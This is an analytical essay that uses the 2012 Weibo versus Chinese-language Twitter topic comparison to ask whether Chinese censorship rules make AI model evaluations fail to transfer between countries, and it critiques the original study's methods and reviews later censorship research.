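# Chinese content restrictions on AI models, and what the Weibo–Twitter comparison implies for testing models across countries

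## The platform comparison and the argument drawn from it

Sina Weibo is a Chinese microblogging service where people publish short public posts. Chinese law requires its operator to keep certain subjects and opinions off the site. Twitter, its closest American counterpart, had no such obligation, and many people posted on it in Chinese in 2012. In *Topical differences between Chinese language Twitter and Sina Weibo*, Zhang and Gonçalves (2015) compared posts from throughout that year. They found no topic that ranked among the hundred most popular on both services, a difference referred to here as the topic gap.

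Companies that offer AI chatbots in China now work under similar rules. If such rules made the two microblogs diverge, they might also make AI models diverge, and researchers who test a model in one country might then learn little about the model people use in another. The argument from microblogs to chatbots has several steps, and evidence for one step often doesn't support the next.

### Two microblogs in 2012

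Twitter started in 2006 and by March 2012 counted more than 140 million active users, who sent 340 million posts a day of at most 140 characters each. Sina, one of China's big web companies, launched Weibo, a similar service, in August 2009. Users could follow anyone without asking, pass on other people's posts and write up to 140 Chinese characters, enough for a short paragraph because one character often stands for a whole word. Weibo Corporation's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2014), the prospectus for its sale of shares in New York, gives 96.7 million monthly active users for December 2012. Zhang and Gonçalves write of "over 500M users", which probably counts registered accounts.

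People in China could not easily choose between Weibo and Twitter. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *China blocks Twitter before Tiananmen* (2009) reported that Twitter became unreachable from China two days before the twentieth anniversary of the killings of 4 June 1989. Zhang and Gonçalves date the block to July 2009, and Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, describes Twitter and Facebook as unreachable after the riots in Xinjiang that month. These accounts could both be right if a second block followed the one in June. In 2012, Twitter was still unreachable for anyone in China without a virtual private network, which routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere.

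The July riots also led to the closure of Weibo's early Chinese rivals. Three days after the violence began, the government asked the microblogs Fanfou and Jiwai to shut down, according to Human Rights in China. Sina opened Weibo the month after Fanfou closed. Beach (2013) reports in *Challenged in China* that Fanfou stayed closed for 16 months, and quotes the newsletter editor Bill Bishop, who said Sina rose because it had a good product and, unlike Fanfou, knew how to stay on good terms with the government.

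### How the state delegates censorship

*An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (2011) distinguishes three ways a government can restrict the internet: blocking traffic on the network, policing users, and pressing companies to censor themselves. China uses all three. It blocked Twitter on the network but relied mainly on Weibo to censor itself. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the latter arrangement as delegated, with companies monitoring and removing content while a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, monitors the companies and may fine them or shut them down.

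The legal basis is the State Council of China's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000), which predates microblogging and forbids internet services to distribute nine categories of content. These include content that subverts state authority, harms "national honour and interests", or spreads rumours or obscenity, and the last category covers anything else that other laws prohibit. A provider that finds such content on its site must stop its spread immediately, keep the records and report it. In serious cases, the authorities can cancel a commercial provider's permit.

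Under delegation, the company has to apply these categories to particular posts, and it often has to guess. Weibo Corporation warned investors in its prospectus that some government policies and internal rules are published late or never, so it might learn of a violation only afterwards. This gives a company reason to delete more than the rules strictly require, because leaving too much online can put it out of business. Deleting too much is also a risk, though a smaller one, since Weibo acknowledged in the same prospectus that censorship may put users off.

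Beach describes how Sina censored Weibo in 2012. Software compared posts with lists of keywords. Some words stopped a post from appearing, others sent it to a human reviewer, and others returned no results in the site's search. Users often reported that only they could see a post they had published. According to a leaked internal notice, staff had to delete "harmful" posts within five minutes. Users who repeatedly broke the rules lost their accounts. Sina did not do all the censoring itself, since police officers had access to Weibo's systems and could enter keywords or remove pictures and videos. It is unclear how many people Sina employed to censor posts. Its chief executive said in 2011 that there were at least 100, while ProPublica's *Weibo IPO Reveals a Company Struggling With Censorship* notes that researchers' estimates exceeded Weibo's entire declared staff of about 2,000, so either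 the estimates were wrong or contractors did the work.

Some of the censorship software that existing Chinese social media sites used was for sale. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, set up their own site and had Chinese firms install the same software.

The state punishes companies that fall short. In March 2012 rumours of a coup spread online after the fall of Bo Xilai, a senior Communist Party politician. Global Voices' *China Social Media Crackdown* (2012) reports that the authorities closed 16 websites and arrested six people, and that the state news agency Xinhua said Sina's microblog and its rival at Tencent had been "criticized and punished accordingly". Both services then switched off comments for three days. Tang's *China lifts microblog controls that sparked outcry* (2012) quotes the companies as saying that the purpose was "cleaning up"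 illegal and harmful information. Three years later the regulator threatened to close Sina's news services, according to *China orders media giant Sina to 'improve censorship'* (2015). In 2017 it imposed "maximum penalties" on Weibo, Baidu and Tencent over banned content, according to *China fines tech firms over online content* (2017). The current Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps the duty to delete and report. Since January 2026 it has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, along with the closure of websites or apps.

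The state decides which categories of content to restrict and sets the penalties, while the company largely chooses the technique. That choice makes little difference to a microblog's readers, who can't find the post either way, but with an AI model it can determine whether a restriction applies only in China or also abroad.

### Models, weights and services

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. It produces whole answers by adding a word or part of a word, then computing again. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers, often many billions, that make up the model. Developers set the weights by training, which adjusts them step by step, first so that the model predicts a huge body of text well, and then so that it answers in ways the developer wants. In the later stage, a developer can train a model to decline certain questions. Such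 a trained refusal is part of the weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusal.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted service, in which a company runs the model on its own servers and offers it through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send prompts to the model. A hosted service usually contains more than the model. The company can add a service filter, separate software that blocks prompts, search results or finished answers, much as Sina's keyword lists blocked posts. It can apply the filter to only some users, and it can change the filter or replace the model overnight.

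Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open weights" for free and run them on a suitable computer anywhere. A downloaded copy keeps all the refusals the model was trained to make, but it doesn't include the filter on the developer's own service. The same product name can therefore refer to an app in Beijing, a paid API used by a programmer in Berlin, and a copy on a university's own machines, and the three may behave differently.

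Evaluating a model means measuring its behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Pan and Xu, for instance, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, because models generate their words partly at random and a single answer is weak evidence of how a model usually responds. They recorded whether the model refused, how long its answer was and whether the answer was badly wrong. Many of the questions were sensitive prompts, meaning questions on subjects the Chinese state restricts. Refusal is the easiest reaction to count, but a model can also steer its answer by evading the question, leaving out the key facts or repeating an official position.

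An evaluation directly describes only the setting in which it was run, which consists of the weights, any service filter, the language of the prompts, the user's location and account, the interface and the date. Researchers tend to test through an API because a program can send thousands of prompts, whereas much of the public uses the app. A result transfers if it also holds in another setting. Nobody can test every setting, so applying an evaluation to a decision about a different setting relies on some transfer, an assumption that is usually unstated.

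### The argument in five premises

The argument from the microblogs to AI models has four premises, listed below, followed by the conclusion they are meant to support.

1. In 2012 Sina Weibo and Chinese-language Twitter had sharply different popular topics.
2. Restriction by the Chinese state caused much of that difference.
3. AI services face restrictions of the same kind.
4. These restrictions change a model's behaviour in some countries and not in others.
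5. So a test in one country can misdescribe the model that people use in another.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and its strength depends on how Zhang and Gonçalves sorted posts into topics. Premise 2 is a causal claim that their study did not establish. They call the reasons for the divergence "hard to discern", and the two services differed in more than their legal duties, since Weibo's users were mostly inside China and Twitter's were mostly outside.

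Premise 3 concerns law. Pan and Xu argue that China's rules for generative AI follow the same delegated model as its rules for platforms, and on that general point the premise looks sound. But an AI company has to control what its own product writes, and it can work on the model before anybody uses it. Weibo had to control what millions of users wrote, and could only respond to posts as they appeared.

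Because of that difference, premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, and it is the weakest premise in the argument. If the law requires a company to keep its chatbot away from a subject, the company can filter the service only for users in China, so that the chatbot's behaviour changes at the border. It can instead train the refusal into the model's weights, so that users in Shanghai and São Paulo get the same refusal. Either approach obeys the law, but only the first makes premise 4 true. The restriction might also depend on the language of the prompt, in which case someone writing in Chinese in Toronto would meet it and someone writing in English in Beijing would not. In several tests of AI models, restrictions appeared to depend more on the model or the language than on the user's location.

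The conclusion is only that tests can mislead in this way, so a single well-documented case would make it true. Showing that they often do, or that they mislead about anything beyond Chinese politics, would take much more evidence.

The microblog comparison cannot settle premise 5, which could be true or false whether or not premises 1 and 2 hold. Researchers could test premise 5 directly by sending the same prompts to the same service from two countries. The platform study cannot replace that test, but it gives researchers a reason to look for a similar divergence in AI, and perhaps some idea of how large a divergence between restricted and unrestricted services can get. The topic gap also reflects what people chose, or dared, to write, whereas an evaluation measures replies to prompts the researcher wrote. A closer AI counterpart to the topic gap would be a difference in the share of prompts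 that users devote to each subject, which a standard evaluation does not measure.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People discussing Chinese AI tend to confuse three claims: that Chinese models differ from other models, that the same model behaves differently in different countries, and that a test misses the difference. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

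To show that Chinese models differ from others, researchers compare models from different developers and keep everything else the same, including where they send the prompts from. This comparison most resembles the one between Weibo and Twitter, which were also products of different companies. Even if the models differ greatly, the results for each model can still hold fully in other countries. If a Chinese model refuses a question because of its weights, a laboratory running those weights in London will see the same refusal as a user running them in Chengdu.

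To show that one model differs between countries, researchers have to test the same model and change only the user's location. A developer of any nationality could produce such a difference, for example if an American company filtered its chatbot in a single market to satisfy a local law. Even a careful comparison of a Chinese chatbot with an American one cannot show whether either differs between countries, just as comparing Weibo with Twitter could not show whether Weibo itself looked different from Paris.

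Whether a test misses a difference in behavior depends on the test as well as the model. A service may behave differently in two countries, but evaluators who know this can detect the difference by sending prompts from both. If the evaluation covers only arithmetic, which is not censored, the restrictions would not affect the results. A test can also miss a difference within a single city, if the evaluators use an API without a service filter while everyone else uses an app that has one.

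## What the 2012 data on Weibo and Twitter showed

Zhang and Gonçalves support premise 1, the difference in popular topics, with two lists of ten topics and several percentages. The lists clearly differ, but the percentages need more care because some contradict each other and one doesn't measure overlap.

### Where the posts came from

The Weibo posts came from the University of Hong Kong's *Open Weiboscope Data Access*, a public archive that holds 226.8 million posts from 2012. The university's researchers had been copying the posts of more than 350,000 accounts with over 1,000 followers each, and in 2012 they added some accounts chosen at random. King-wa Fu, one of these researchers, said they tracked 300,000 accounts out of 300 million and called the result a "small snapshot" of Weibo, according to AFP's *Software identifies censored China microblog posts* (2012). Zhang and Gonçalves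 kept the 216.8 million posts that language-detection software classed as Chinese.

The tweets came from the Gardenhose, a feed that gave researchers a random tenth of all tweets. The sample included 12.3 million tweets in Chinese, so people probably wrote about 120 million that year.

The Twitter sample therefore represents the average tweet, while the Weibo sample leans towards accounts with an audience, such as celebrities, magazines and brands. This difference could make Weibo look more focused on entertainment than it was, though nobody has measured by how much.

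Among posts tagged with a location, 94.8% of weibos came from inside China and 93.7% of tweets came from outside it. These figures may understate Twitter use in China, since people who got around the country's block on Twitter had good reason not to share their location.

### From hashtags to topics

Users add hashtags, which are labels marked with the # sign, to help others find their posts. Only 17% of the tweets and 9% of the weibos had one. Zhang and Gonçalves used these posts to define topics, then tried to sort all the other posts into those topics.

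The researchers first removed web addresses and usernames, converted traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones, and split the text into words, which Chinese writing does not separate with spaces. They kept mainly nouns, names and verbs. Then they joined all the posts with the same hashtag into one document and described it by its ten most frequent words, each weighted by TF-IDF.

Term frequency (TF) is how often a word occurs in a document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, the method needs both because frequency alone would turn words like "this" into topics, and rarity alone would make every unusual word its own topic. A common formula multiplies the word's count by the logarithm of the ratio of total documents to documents containing the word.

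Suppose there are only four hashtags (#wukan, #villagers, #concert and #game) and logarithms are base 2. The counts below are invented and cover the first three hashtags.

| Word | Hashtags that contain it | IDF | Count and weight in #wukan | Count and weight in #villagers | Count and weight in #concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| today | 4 of 4 | 0 | 5 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| protest | 2 of 4 | 1 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
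| village | 2 of 4 | 1 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| song | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 4 |

"Today" is the most frequent word in all three documents, but it gets no weight because it appears everywhere. The remaining weights work like coordinates: #wukan is at (4, 3, 0), #villagers at (3, 4, 0) and #concert at (0, 0, 4). To get the cosine similarity of two hashtags, multiply their matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. For #wukan and #villagers this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04. #wukan and #concert share no weighted word, so their distance is 1. (The formula that Zhang and Gonçalves print under the name of distance is really the one for similarity, but they describe 0 as identical and 1 as completely different, which fits distance.)

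The study combined hashtags that lay close together into single topics. Zhang's example in the NYU Center for Data Science article is "#debate" and "#debatenight", which refer to the same event. This reduced the 100 most used hashtags on each platform to 83 topics on Weibo and 58 on Twitter. The study then used the 1,000 largest topics on each platform.

A post without a hashtag went to the nearest topic if the distance was below 0.9, which is a loose cutoff. In the example, a post that contains "protest" once and "song" once is at (1, 0, 2). This is 0.11 from #concert and 0.64 from #wukan, so the post correctly goes to #concert. But if the platform had no concert topic, the same post would count as being about Wukan because of a single word.

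Zhang and Gonçalves chose a cutoff of 0.9 because 65% of tweets and 76% of weibos lay within that distance of the centre of their own topic, whereas on average only 9.2% of posts outside a topic did. If that error rate held for all thousand topics, an average post would fall within the cutoff for about 92 unrelated topics, yet most posts matched no topic at all. These results can both be right if a minority of posts produced most of the false matches, or if the error rate came from a different set of posts, but it is unclear from the paper whether either explanation is correct.

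### The two lists

These are the ten largest topics on each service, with the share of posts that Zhang and Gonçalves give for each.

| Rank | Sina Weibo | Share of weibos | Chinese-language Twitter | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An online game | 0.51% | Chen Guangcheng, civil rights activist | 3.56% |
| 2 | Raymond Lam, singer | 0.39% | Wukan protest | 2.56% |
| 3 | Good morning / good night | 0.38% | Free Tibet | 1.62% |
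| 4 | Sina Weibo app | 0.36% | Li Wangyang, labour activist | 0.09% (probably 1.41%) |
| 5 | Jokes | 0.07% | @wenyunch, a Twitter account | 0.97% |
| 6 | Meitu, a photo-editing app | 0.04% | Tibetan Uprising Day | 0.88% |
| 7 | Reposting to win a prize | 0.04% | Dalai Lama | 0.68% |
| 8 | WeicoLomo, a video app | 0.04% | Diaoyu Islands | 0.66% |
| 9 | Han Geng, singer and actor | 0.03% | iPad games | 0.61% |
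| 10 | New version of Sina Weibo | 0.02% | An Android game | 0.48% |

Eight of Twitter's ten topics are political, and none of Weibo's are. Chen escaped from house arrest in April 2012 and took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing. Residents of Wukan, a village in southern China, had driven out local officials in a land dispute. The Diaoyu Islands, which China and Japan both claim, are the only one of the eight political topics on which Chinese protesters and their government broadly agreed.

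Attention on Twitter was also much more concentrated. Weibo's ten biggest topics together accounted for 1.88% of weibos, while Chen alone accounted for a larger share of tweets.

Wu and Mai (2019), in *Talking About and Beyond Censorship*, also contrast a highly political Chinese-language Twitter with a Weibo dominated by entertainment, sport and advertising. But they take this contrast from earlier research, and their own data cover only tweets about internet censorship, so their article doesn't replicate the result.

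The published percentages contain two inconsistencies. On Twitter, Li Wangyang has 0.09% but ranks above a topic with 0.97%. The listed Twitter shares add up to 12.11%, while the total given in the text is 13.43%. A share of 1.41% for Li would fix both the ranking and the sum. This mistake is harmless, though it also appears in the version that Zhang and Gonçalves published in 2016. The inconsistency for Weibo is larger. Its Top 100 topics are reported to have 9.01% of posts, but the tenth topic has only 0.02%. The ninety topics below it can have no more than that each, so the whole hundred comes to about 4% at most. Either the 9.01% or several of the listed shares must be wrong.

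### How much the platforms overlapped

The claim that the two Top 100 lists had "no common entries" appears only in the abstract, and the body of the paper doesn't explain what would have counted as a common entry. The criterion can't have been the 0.9 cutoff, because about 9% of the 10,000 pairs between the two lists were closer than that. Zhang and Gonçalves may have looked for identical hashtags or compared the topics by eye. If they compared hashtags, one event with two different names would have counted as two topics. Readers can check only the ten topics printed for each platform, and those clearly don't match.

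The comparison of all 1,000 topics on each platform is less informative than it looks, because a low percentage of close pairs is compatible with complete overlap. Zhang and Gonçalves paired every Twitter topic with every Weibo topic, a million pairs in all, and were surprised that only 8.9% had a distance below 0.9. If the two platforms had exactly the same thousand topics, each far from all the others, every topic would be close only to the identical topic on the other platform. Only 1,000 of the million pairs, or 0.1%, would then be close.

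The 8.9% figure doesn't suggest that the platforms had much in common either. It is about the same as the 9.2% of posts that came within the cutoff of a topic they didn't belong to, so unrelated topics might produce it by chance. Each topic consists of only ten words, and if all had equal weight, a pair would need to share just two words to count as close. A better measure would find the nearest Weibo topic to each Twitter topic and count how many of these pairs matched convincingly. It would also need a baseline, such as the number of matches between two random halves of the Weibo accounts.

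The share of each platform's posts that fit the other platform's topics is more useful, but only if it is compared with the share that fit its own.

| | Fit Twitter's Top 1,000 topics | Fit Weibo's Top 1,000 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 34.5% | 9.2% |
| Weibos | 4.4% | 20.8% |

Only 34.5% of tweets fitted Twitter's own popular topics, so that figure is a fairer benchmark than 100% for the 9.2% that fitted Weibo's. Tweets fitted Twitter's topics nearly four times as often as Weibo's, and weibos fitted Weibo's topics nearly five times as often as Twitter's. These ratios still indicate a large difference in topic mix, meaning the share of posts on each subject. They also leave out most posts, since about two thirds of tweets and four fifths of weibos fitted no popular topic on their own platform.

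It is also unclear what the 9.2% and the 4.4% are percentages of. Zhang and Gonçalves introduce them just after describing how they handled "unclassified" posts, which had not fitted a topic on their own platform. If the figures refer only to these posts, they amount to about 6% of all tweets and 3.5% of all weibos. Zhang and Gonçalves also assigned each post only to the closest topic on either platform, so a tweet that fitted a Twitter topic well and a Weibo topic almost as well would count only for Twitter. This rule makes the overlap look smaller than it was, while the loose cutoff makes it look larger, and it isn't possible to tell from the published figures which effect is stronger.

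The abstract overstates the difference when it calls the cultural and political content of Twitter "practically non existent" on Weibo. If 4.4% of all weibos fitted Twitter's popular topics, the archive contained about 9.5 million such posts. Many were probably about games or music, which were also among Twitter's topics, but the study did not count how many were political. A subject can also attract many posts on a service as large as Weibo without reaching a Top 100.

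### Hashtags, apps and spam

Some of the topics aren't subjects of conversation. Six of Weibo's ten are games, apps, new software or prize draws, and they make up more than half the posts in its Top 10. Twitter's Top 100 included "fb" (for Facebook), "AutoShare" and "bot". Zhang and Gonçalves acknowledge that some hashtags stand for commercial apps and suggest that human annotators could separate them out in future work. Removing them would change the rankings but probably not the contrast between the platforms. Without its games and apps, Weibo's list consists of greetings, jokes and two singers, while Twitter's consists of eight political topics.

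Spam is a more serious worry, because spammers in 2012 targeted some of the subjects that rank highest on Twitter. KrebsOnSecurity's *Twitter bots target Tibetan protests* (2012) reported in March that apparently automated accounts were sending so many meaningless tweets with #tibet and #freetibet that people could no longer use the hashtags to follow events. "Free Tibet" is third on the Twitter list. Verkamp and Gupta's *Five Incidents, One Theme* examined five political events of 2011 and 2012, two of them related to China, and found that spam had flooded the hashtags in each case. According to casilli.fr's *Spamming social media to mute political dissent* (2013), spam far outnumbered the activists' messages in one of the two China-related cases.

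Twitter's fifth topic, "@wenyunch", is apparently the account of the activist Wen Yunchao. *Cyber Attacks against Me*, Wen's testimony for a commission of the US Congress, describes about a year of spam on Twitter that peaked at 590,000 messages in 24 hours on 25 April 2012. A one-tenth sample would contain about 59,000 of these. The topic's 0.97% share is about 119,000 tweets in the sample, so spam from that day alone could account for about half of the topic, if the messages were in Chinese and were assigned to it. Zhang and Gonçalves don't say whether they looked for spam. If they left it in, some of Chinese speakers' apparent interest in politics was an effort to drown out political discussion.

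Later data illustrate how few accounts can dominate a subject. Bolsover and Howard (2018), in *Chinese computational propaganda*, collected 1.2 million tweets with China-related hashtags in early 2017 and found that the 100 most active accounts had posted 28% of them. Twitter had suspended 18 of these accounts by the time of the analysis, and the researchers judged the rest to be automated. Eleven accounts that opposed the Chinese government produced almost 90% of the tweets with the Chinese hashtag for "human rights". Conditions may have been different in 2012, but a ranking by number of posts can't distinguish topics that interest many people from topics that a few people post about heavily using software.

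### An earlier comparison

A year earlier, Yu, Asur and Huberman of HP Labs had already compared the two services in *What Trends in Chinese Social Media* (2011), but their Twitter data came from a different group, users worldwide writing in any language. Over 30 days they recorded 4,411 keywords from Weibo's hourly list of trending terms, and they compared these with 16.32 million tweets on 3,361 trending topics. They studied whose posts made topics trend but didn't calculate how many topics the two services shared.

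Of the 20 most influential accounts on Weibo, 16 were unverified and mostly collected jokes, film trivia, horoscopes, music and the like. The other four belonged to a fashion magazine, a clothing brand, a travel magazine and a singer. News organisations such as CNN and the New York Times dominated Twitter's equivalent list, although an account called LadyGonga came fourth. Reposts made up about 62% of the posts on Weibo's trending topics and 31% on Twitter's.

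Yu and colleagues also found that 56% of posts by 1,732 random Weibo users included an image. This may be one reason so few weibos fitted any topic in the 2012 data, since a method based on words doesn't capture what a picture shows.

The same team later found that much of this popularity was artificial. *Artificial Inflation* (Yu, Asur and Huberman, 2012) reports that when they rechecked accounts that had posted on trending topics, Sina had deleted 4,985 of them, or 1.08%. Posts and reposts by these accounts were behind 49% of all reposts in the sample. Most of the users whose posts they boosted had verified accounts. The researchers inspected 50 of these verified accounts and found mainly businesses, such as travel agencies, supermarkets and hospitals. They treated deletion as a sign of spamming because they reasoned that Sina removed individual posts, not whole accounts, when the content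 was sensitive. Beach's description of Weibo's censorship casts some doubt on this, because repeat offenders did lose their accounts. But many of the deleted accounts had reposted a single user dozens of times, which looks much more like paid promotion than dissent.

Weibo thus leaned more towards entertainment than either Twitter as a whole or its small Chinese-speaking part. The two Twitter populations also differed from each other, with news and sport prominent worldwide, while dissidents, Tibet and a village revolt led the list in Chinese. The size of the topic gap in 2012 therefore partly reflects how unusual Chinese-language Twitter was, as well as what was missing from Weibo.

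## Why the two platforms differed

According to Premise 2, restriction by the Chinese state explains much of the topic gap. Zhang and Gonçalves found the reasons hard to discern, but they suggest that people in China likely either cared little about politics or avoided discussing it in public. They add that each platform may have developed its own customs. They doubt that technical differences mattered much, since neither service was better suited to discussing Twitter's popular topics. They examined deleted posts but don't list deletion by Sina as an explanation.

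### Five possible causes

A subject could be popular on Twitter but missing from Weibo's list for at least five reasons. The table uses the Wukan protest, second on the Twitter list, as an example.

| Cause | Why a post about Wukan is missing from Weibo | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Someone publishes it and Sina removes it | The post, if they copied it in time, and an error message afterwards |
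| Blocking before publication | Someone submits it, but software or a reviewer stops it from appearing | Nothing, unless they submitted the post themselves |
| Self-censorship | Someone would like to write it but fears deletion or punishment | Nothing directly |
| Different users | The people who would write it are on Twitter | Some users' locations and languages |
| Different interests or customs | Weibo's users prefer other subjects, or think Weibo is the wrong place for politics | What people read or post once they have uncensored access |

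Deletion, blocking and self-censorship all result from content restriction. The platforms may also have differed because their users had different backgrounds and interests, but the state can influence those too. China's block on Twitter helped determine who used which service, and people who have never seen uncensored news may not know whether they would want it.

### The deleted posts

The Weibo archive includes some posts that later became unavailable. Zhang and Gonçalves treated a post as censored if Weibo's API returned the message "permission denied". They found 74,132 such posts, or 0.034% of the weibos in the study.

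Restoring these posts would hardly change Weibo's ranking. Only 1,558 of them fit any of Twitter's Top 100 topics. Weibo's tenth-largest topic, with a share of 0.02%, had about 43,000 posts. Even if all 1,558 had been about Wukan, that topic would have needed about 28 times as many to match it. The deletions the study could observe therefore did not directly cause the topic gap.

The study also ranked Twitter's Top 100 topics by number of tweets and by number of deleted weibos. The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.31. This measure is 1 if the rankings put every pair of topics in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. A value of 0.31 means they agreed on about 65% of pairs, assuming no ties. Unrelated rankings would almost never agree this well by chance (p = 0.000004), so topics that were popular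 on Twitter did tend to have more deleted weibos. But Zhang and Gonçalves don't give the same correlation for weibos that survived. Broad topics may match more posts of every kind, whether deleted or not. If so, the surviving weibos would show a similar pattern, and the 0.31 would be poor evidence of censorship.

Zhang and Gonçalves consider the deleted posts "a small indication" of self-censorship because those posts were more political than Weibo's popular topics. Yet only three of the ten Twitter topics with the most deleted Weibo posts are clearly political: Wukan, Hong Kong's 1 July march and the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. The others include Facebook, adult films and a tag for the song someone is playing. The inference is also a little odd, since people whose posts Sina deleted had evidently not censored themselves. The deletions show that some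 users wanted to discuss Wukan, and may have discouraged others from trying, but they don't show how many people kept quiet.

The 0.034% figure is probably far too low as a measure of restriction. It leaves out censored posts that disappeared with a different message. It also leaves out any that Sina removed before the archive copied them, which could be a lot if staff kept to the five-minute deadline in the leaked notice. Posts that Sina's software stopped before publication never reached the archive. This might be why Chen Guangcheng, the biggest topic on Twitter, isn't among the ten topics with the most deleted weibos. Keyword filters may have blocked posts containing his name before they were published.

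Deletion can also prevent later posts. If Sina deletes a post within minutes, the thousands of reposts that might have followed are never made, and the archive shows at most one missing post.

Another study of Weibo, *Censorship and Deletion Practices in Chinese Social Media* (Bamman, O'Connor and Smith, 2012), found far more deletion. It rechecked about 1.3 million posts from 2011, and more than 16% had been deleted. This figure overstates censorship, since users delete their own posts and Sina removes spam. The differences in deletion rates are more informative. Posts with certain politically sensitive terms were deleted unusually often, and more than half of the posts from Tibet had been deleted, compared with about 12% of those from Beijing.

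### What the censors removed

Censorship could explain the topic gap only if it applied to the subjects that were popular on Twitter. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, investigated which subjects Chinese censors removed. In the first half of 2011 they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, mostly before censors could remove them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They covered blogs and forums but not microblogs. Censors removed about 13% of posts, usually within a day. That is nearly 400 times the rate in the Weibo archive, though the sites were different and the researchers' method was much better at detecting deletions.

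King and colleagues followed 85 topics, found 87 sudden bursts of posts about them, and identified the event behind each burst. They then subtracted the percentage of posts censored at other times from the percentage censored during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with what they call collective action potential, a category that covers protests and crowds, people who had organised them in the past, and nationalist causes that had led to protests. It was −1 point for government policies and −4 for other news. Posts that criticised the government were no more likely to be censored than posts that supported it.

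One heavily censored event had nothing to do with the state. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation led crowds to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed posts about it. King and colleagues conclude that the censors wanted to stop people from gathering, whatever the reason.

In 2013 King and colleagues followed up with an experiment that also covered blocking before publication. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including Sina Weibo, and submitted 1,200 posts they had written themselves. Some posts were about events, such as a land protest in Panxu village, and others were about policies, such as a tax on rents. The team wrote posts for and against the government on each subject and assigned them to accounts at random. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage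 points. Criticising the government instead of supporting it made no clear difference.

Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review before publication. Together they held 40% of all submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were blocked. The rate on Weibo was probably lower, because privately owned sites held fewer posts than government ones. Ordinary users would also lose a smaller share of their posts, since most of what they write isn't about protests or government policy. The keyword filters were crude, and if anything they held posts supporting the government slightly more often than posts criticising it.

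These findings fit part of the Twitter list well. Wukan and Tibetan Uprising Day concern protests, and the Diaoyu Islands are a nationalist cause. Censors would remove posts about such subjects during a protest whatever opinion they expressed. But if censors mostly tolerated complaints about policies and officials, Weibo's users still had plenty of politics to discuss, and none of it reached the ten largest topics. Deletion and blocking may explain why Wukan was missing from Weibo's list, but not why the list had singers and prize draws instead of, say, food prices. One possible explanation is that Sina was stricter than most of the sites in these studies. The experiment included Weibo, but the published averages combine all 100 sites, so they don't show whether it was stricter.

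### Fear or lack of interest

Self-censorship could explain some of the missing politics. King and colleagues expected that the most important things their method could not detect were violence, threats and the self-censorship they cause. Weibo's users also had a new reason to be careful from March 2012, when, according to Zhang and Gonçalves, Weibo began requiring them to link their profiles to their real identities, although they could still display any name they liked.

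If people gain private access to uncensored news, those who follow politics but are afraid to post about it might well read more, whereas those who aren't interested would carry on as before. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people this kind of access in an experiment with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities.

At the end of 2015, researchers offered a randomly chosen group of students 18 months of free access to a service that gets around the Great Firewall. Among students who received only this offer, 55% activated the service. The others probably hadn't simply missed the message, because 86% of the students who won a free video subscription at the same time activated it within a week. Among active users of the uncensored connection, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites.

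Chen and Yang encouraged a second group with the same access to read foreign news. For two months the researchers sent students newsletters describing foreign news sites, with little effect. Then they held four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Students who had activated the service now spent 5.6 minutes a week on that site. These students kept reading after the quizzes ended, and spent more time on the site in weeks when it covered more stories that Chinese media had left out. About 23% of this group later paid to keep their access.

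The students' interest was therefore low at first, but some exposure and a small payment raised it. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, concludes that censorship works partly by reducing demand for sensitive information. If so, earlier restriction may have made Weibo's users less interested in politics, an effect that counting deleted posts would not measure.

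Fear doesn't seem to have affected what the students read very much. They knew the service recorded their browsing, and a majority still used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. Chen and Yang also checked whether students hid their political opinions in the survey. Half of them saw four harmless statements plus "I completely trust the central government of China", and reported only how many of the five they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The other half did the same with just the first four statements. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agreed with the extra statement. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government. When the second half were asked directly, 68.9% said they did not, so almost nobody seems to have been hiding distrust.

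The survey was confidential, though, and people may be much more careful on a public site that has their names. The experiment also measured reading rather than posting, and it took place several years after 2012 among students, mostly at an elite university. The experiment makes low interest a more credible explanation for Weibo's list, but self-censorship may still have mattered.

### Who was on Twitter

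Weibo's users were mostly in China and Twitter's Chinese-language users mostly elsewhere, so the platform study compared people with different news, neighbours and legal risks. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) removed the difference in location by comparing Weibo and Twitter users who were all in mainland China in 2014, and the contrast remained. Among accounts registered in Chinese, the words most typical of Twitter included "government", "citizens" and "freedom". Those most typical of Weibo included "birthday", "play" and "work hard", and none were explicitly political.

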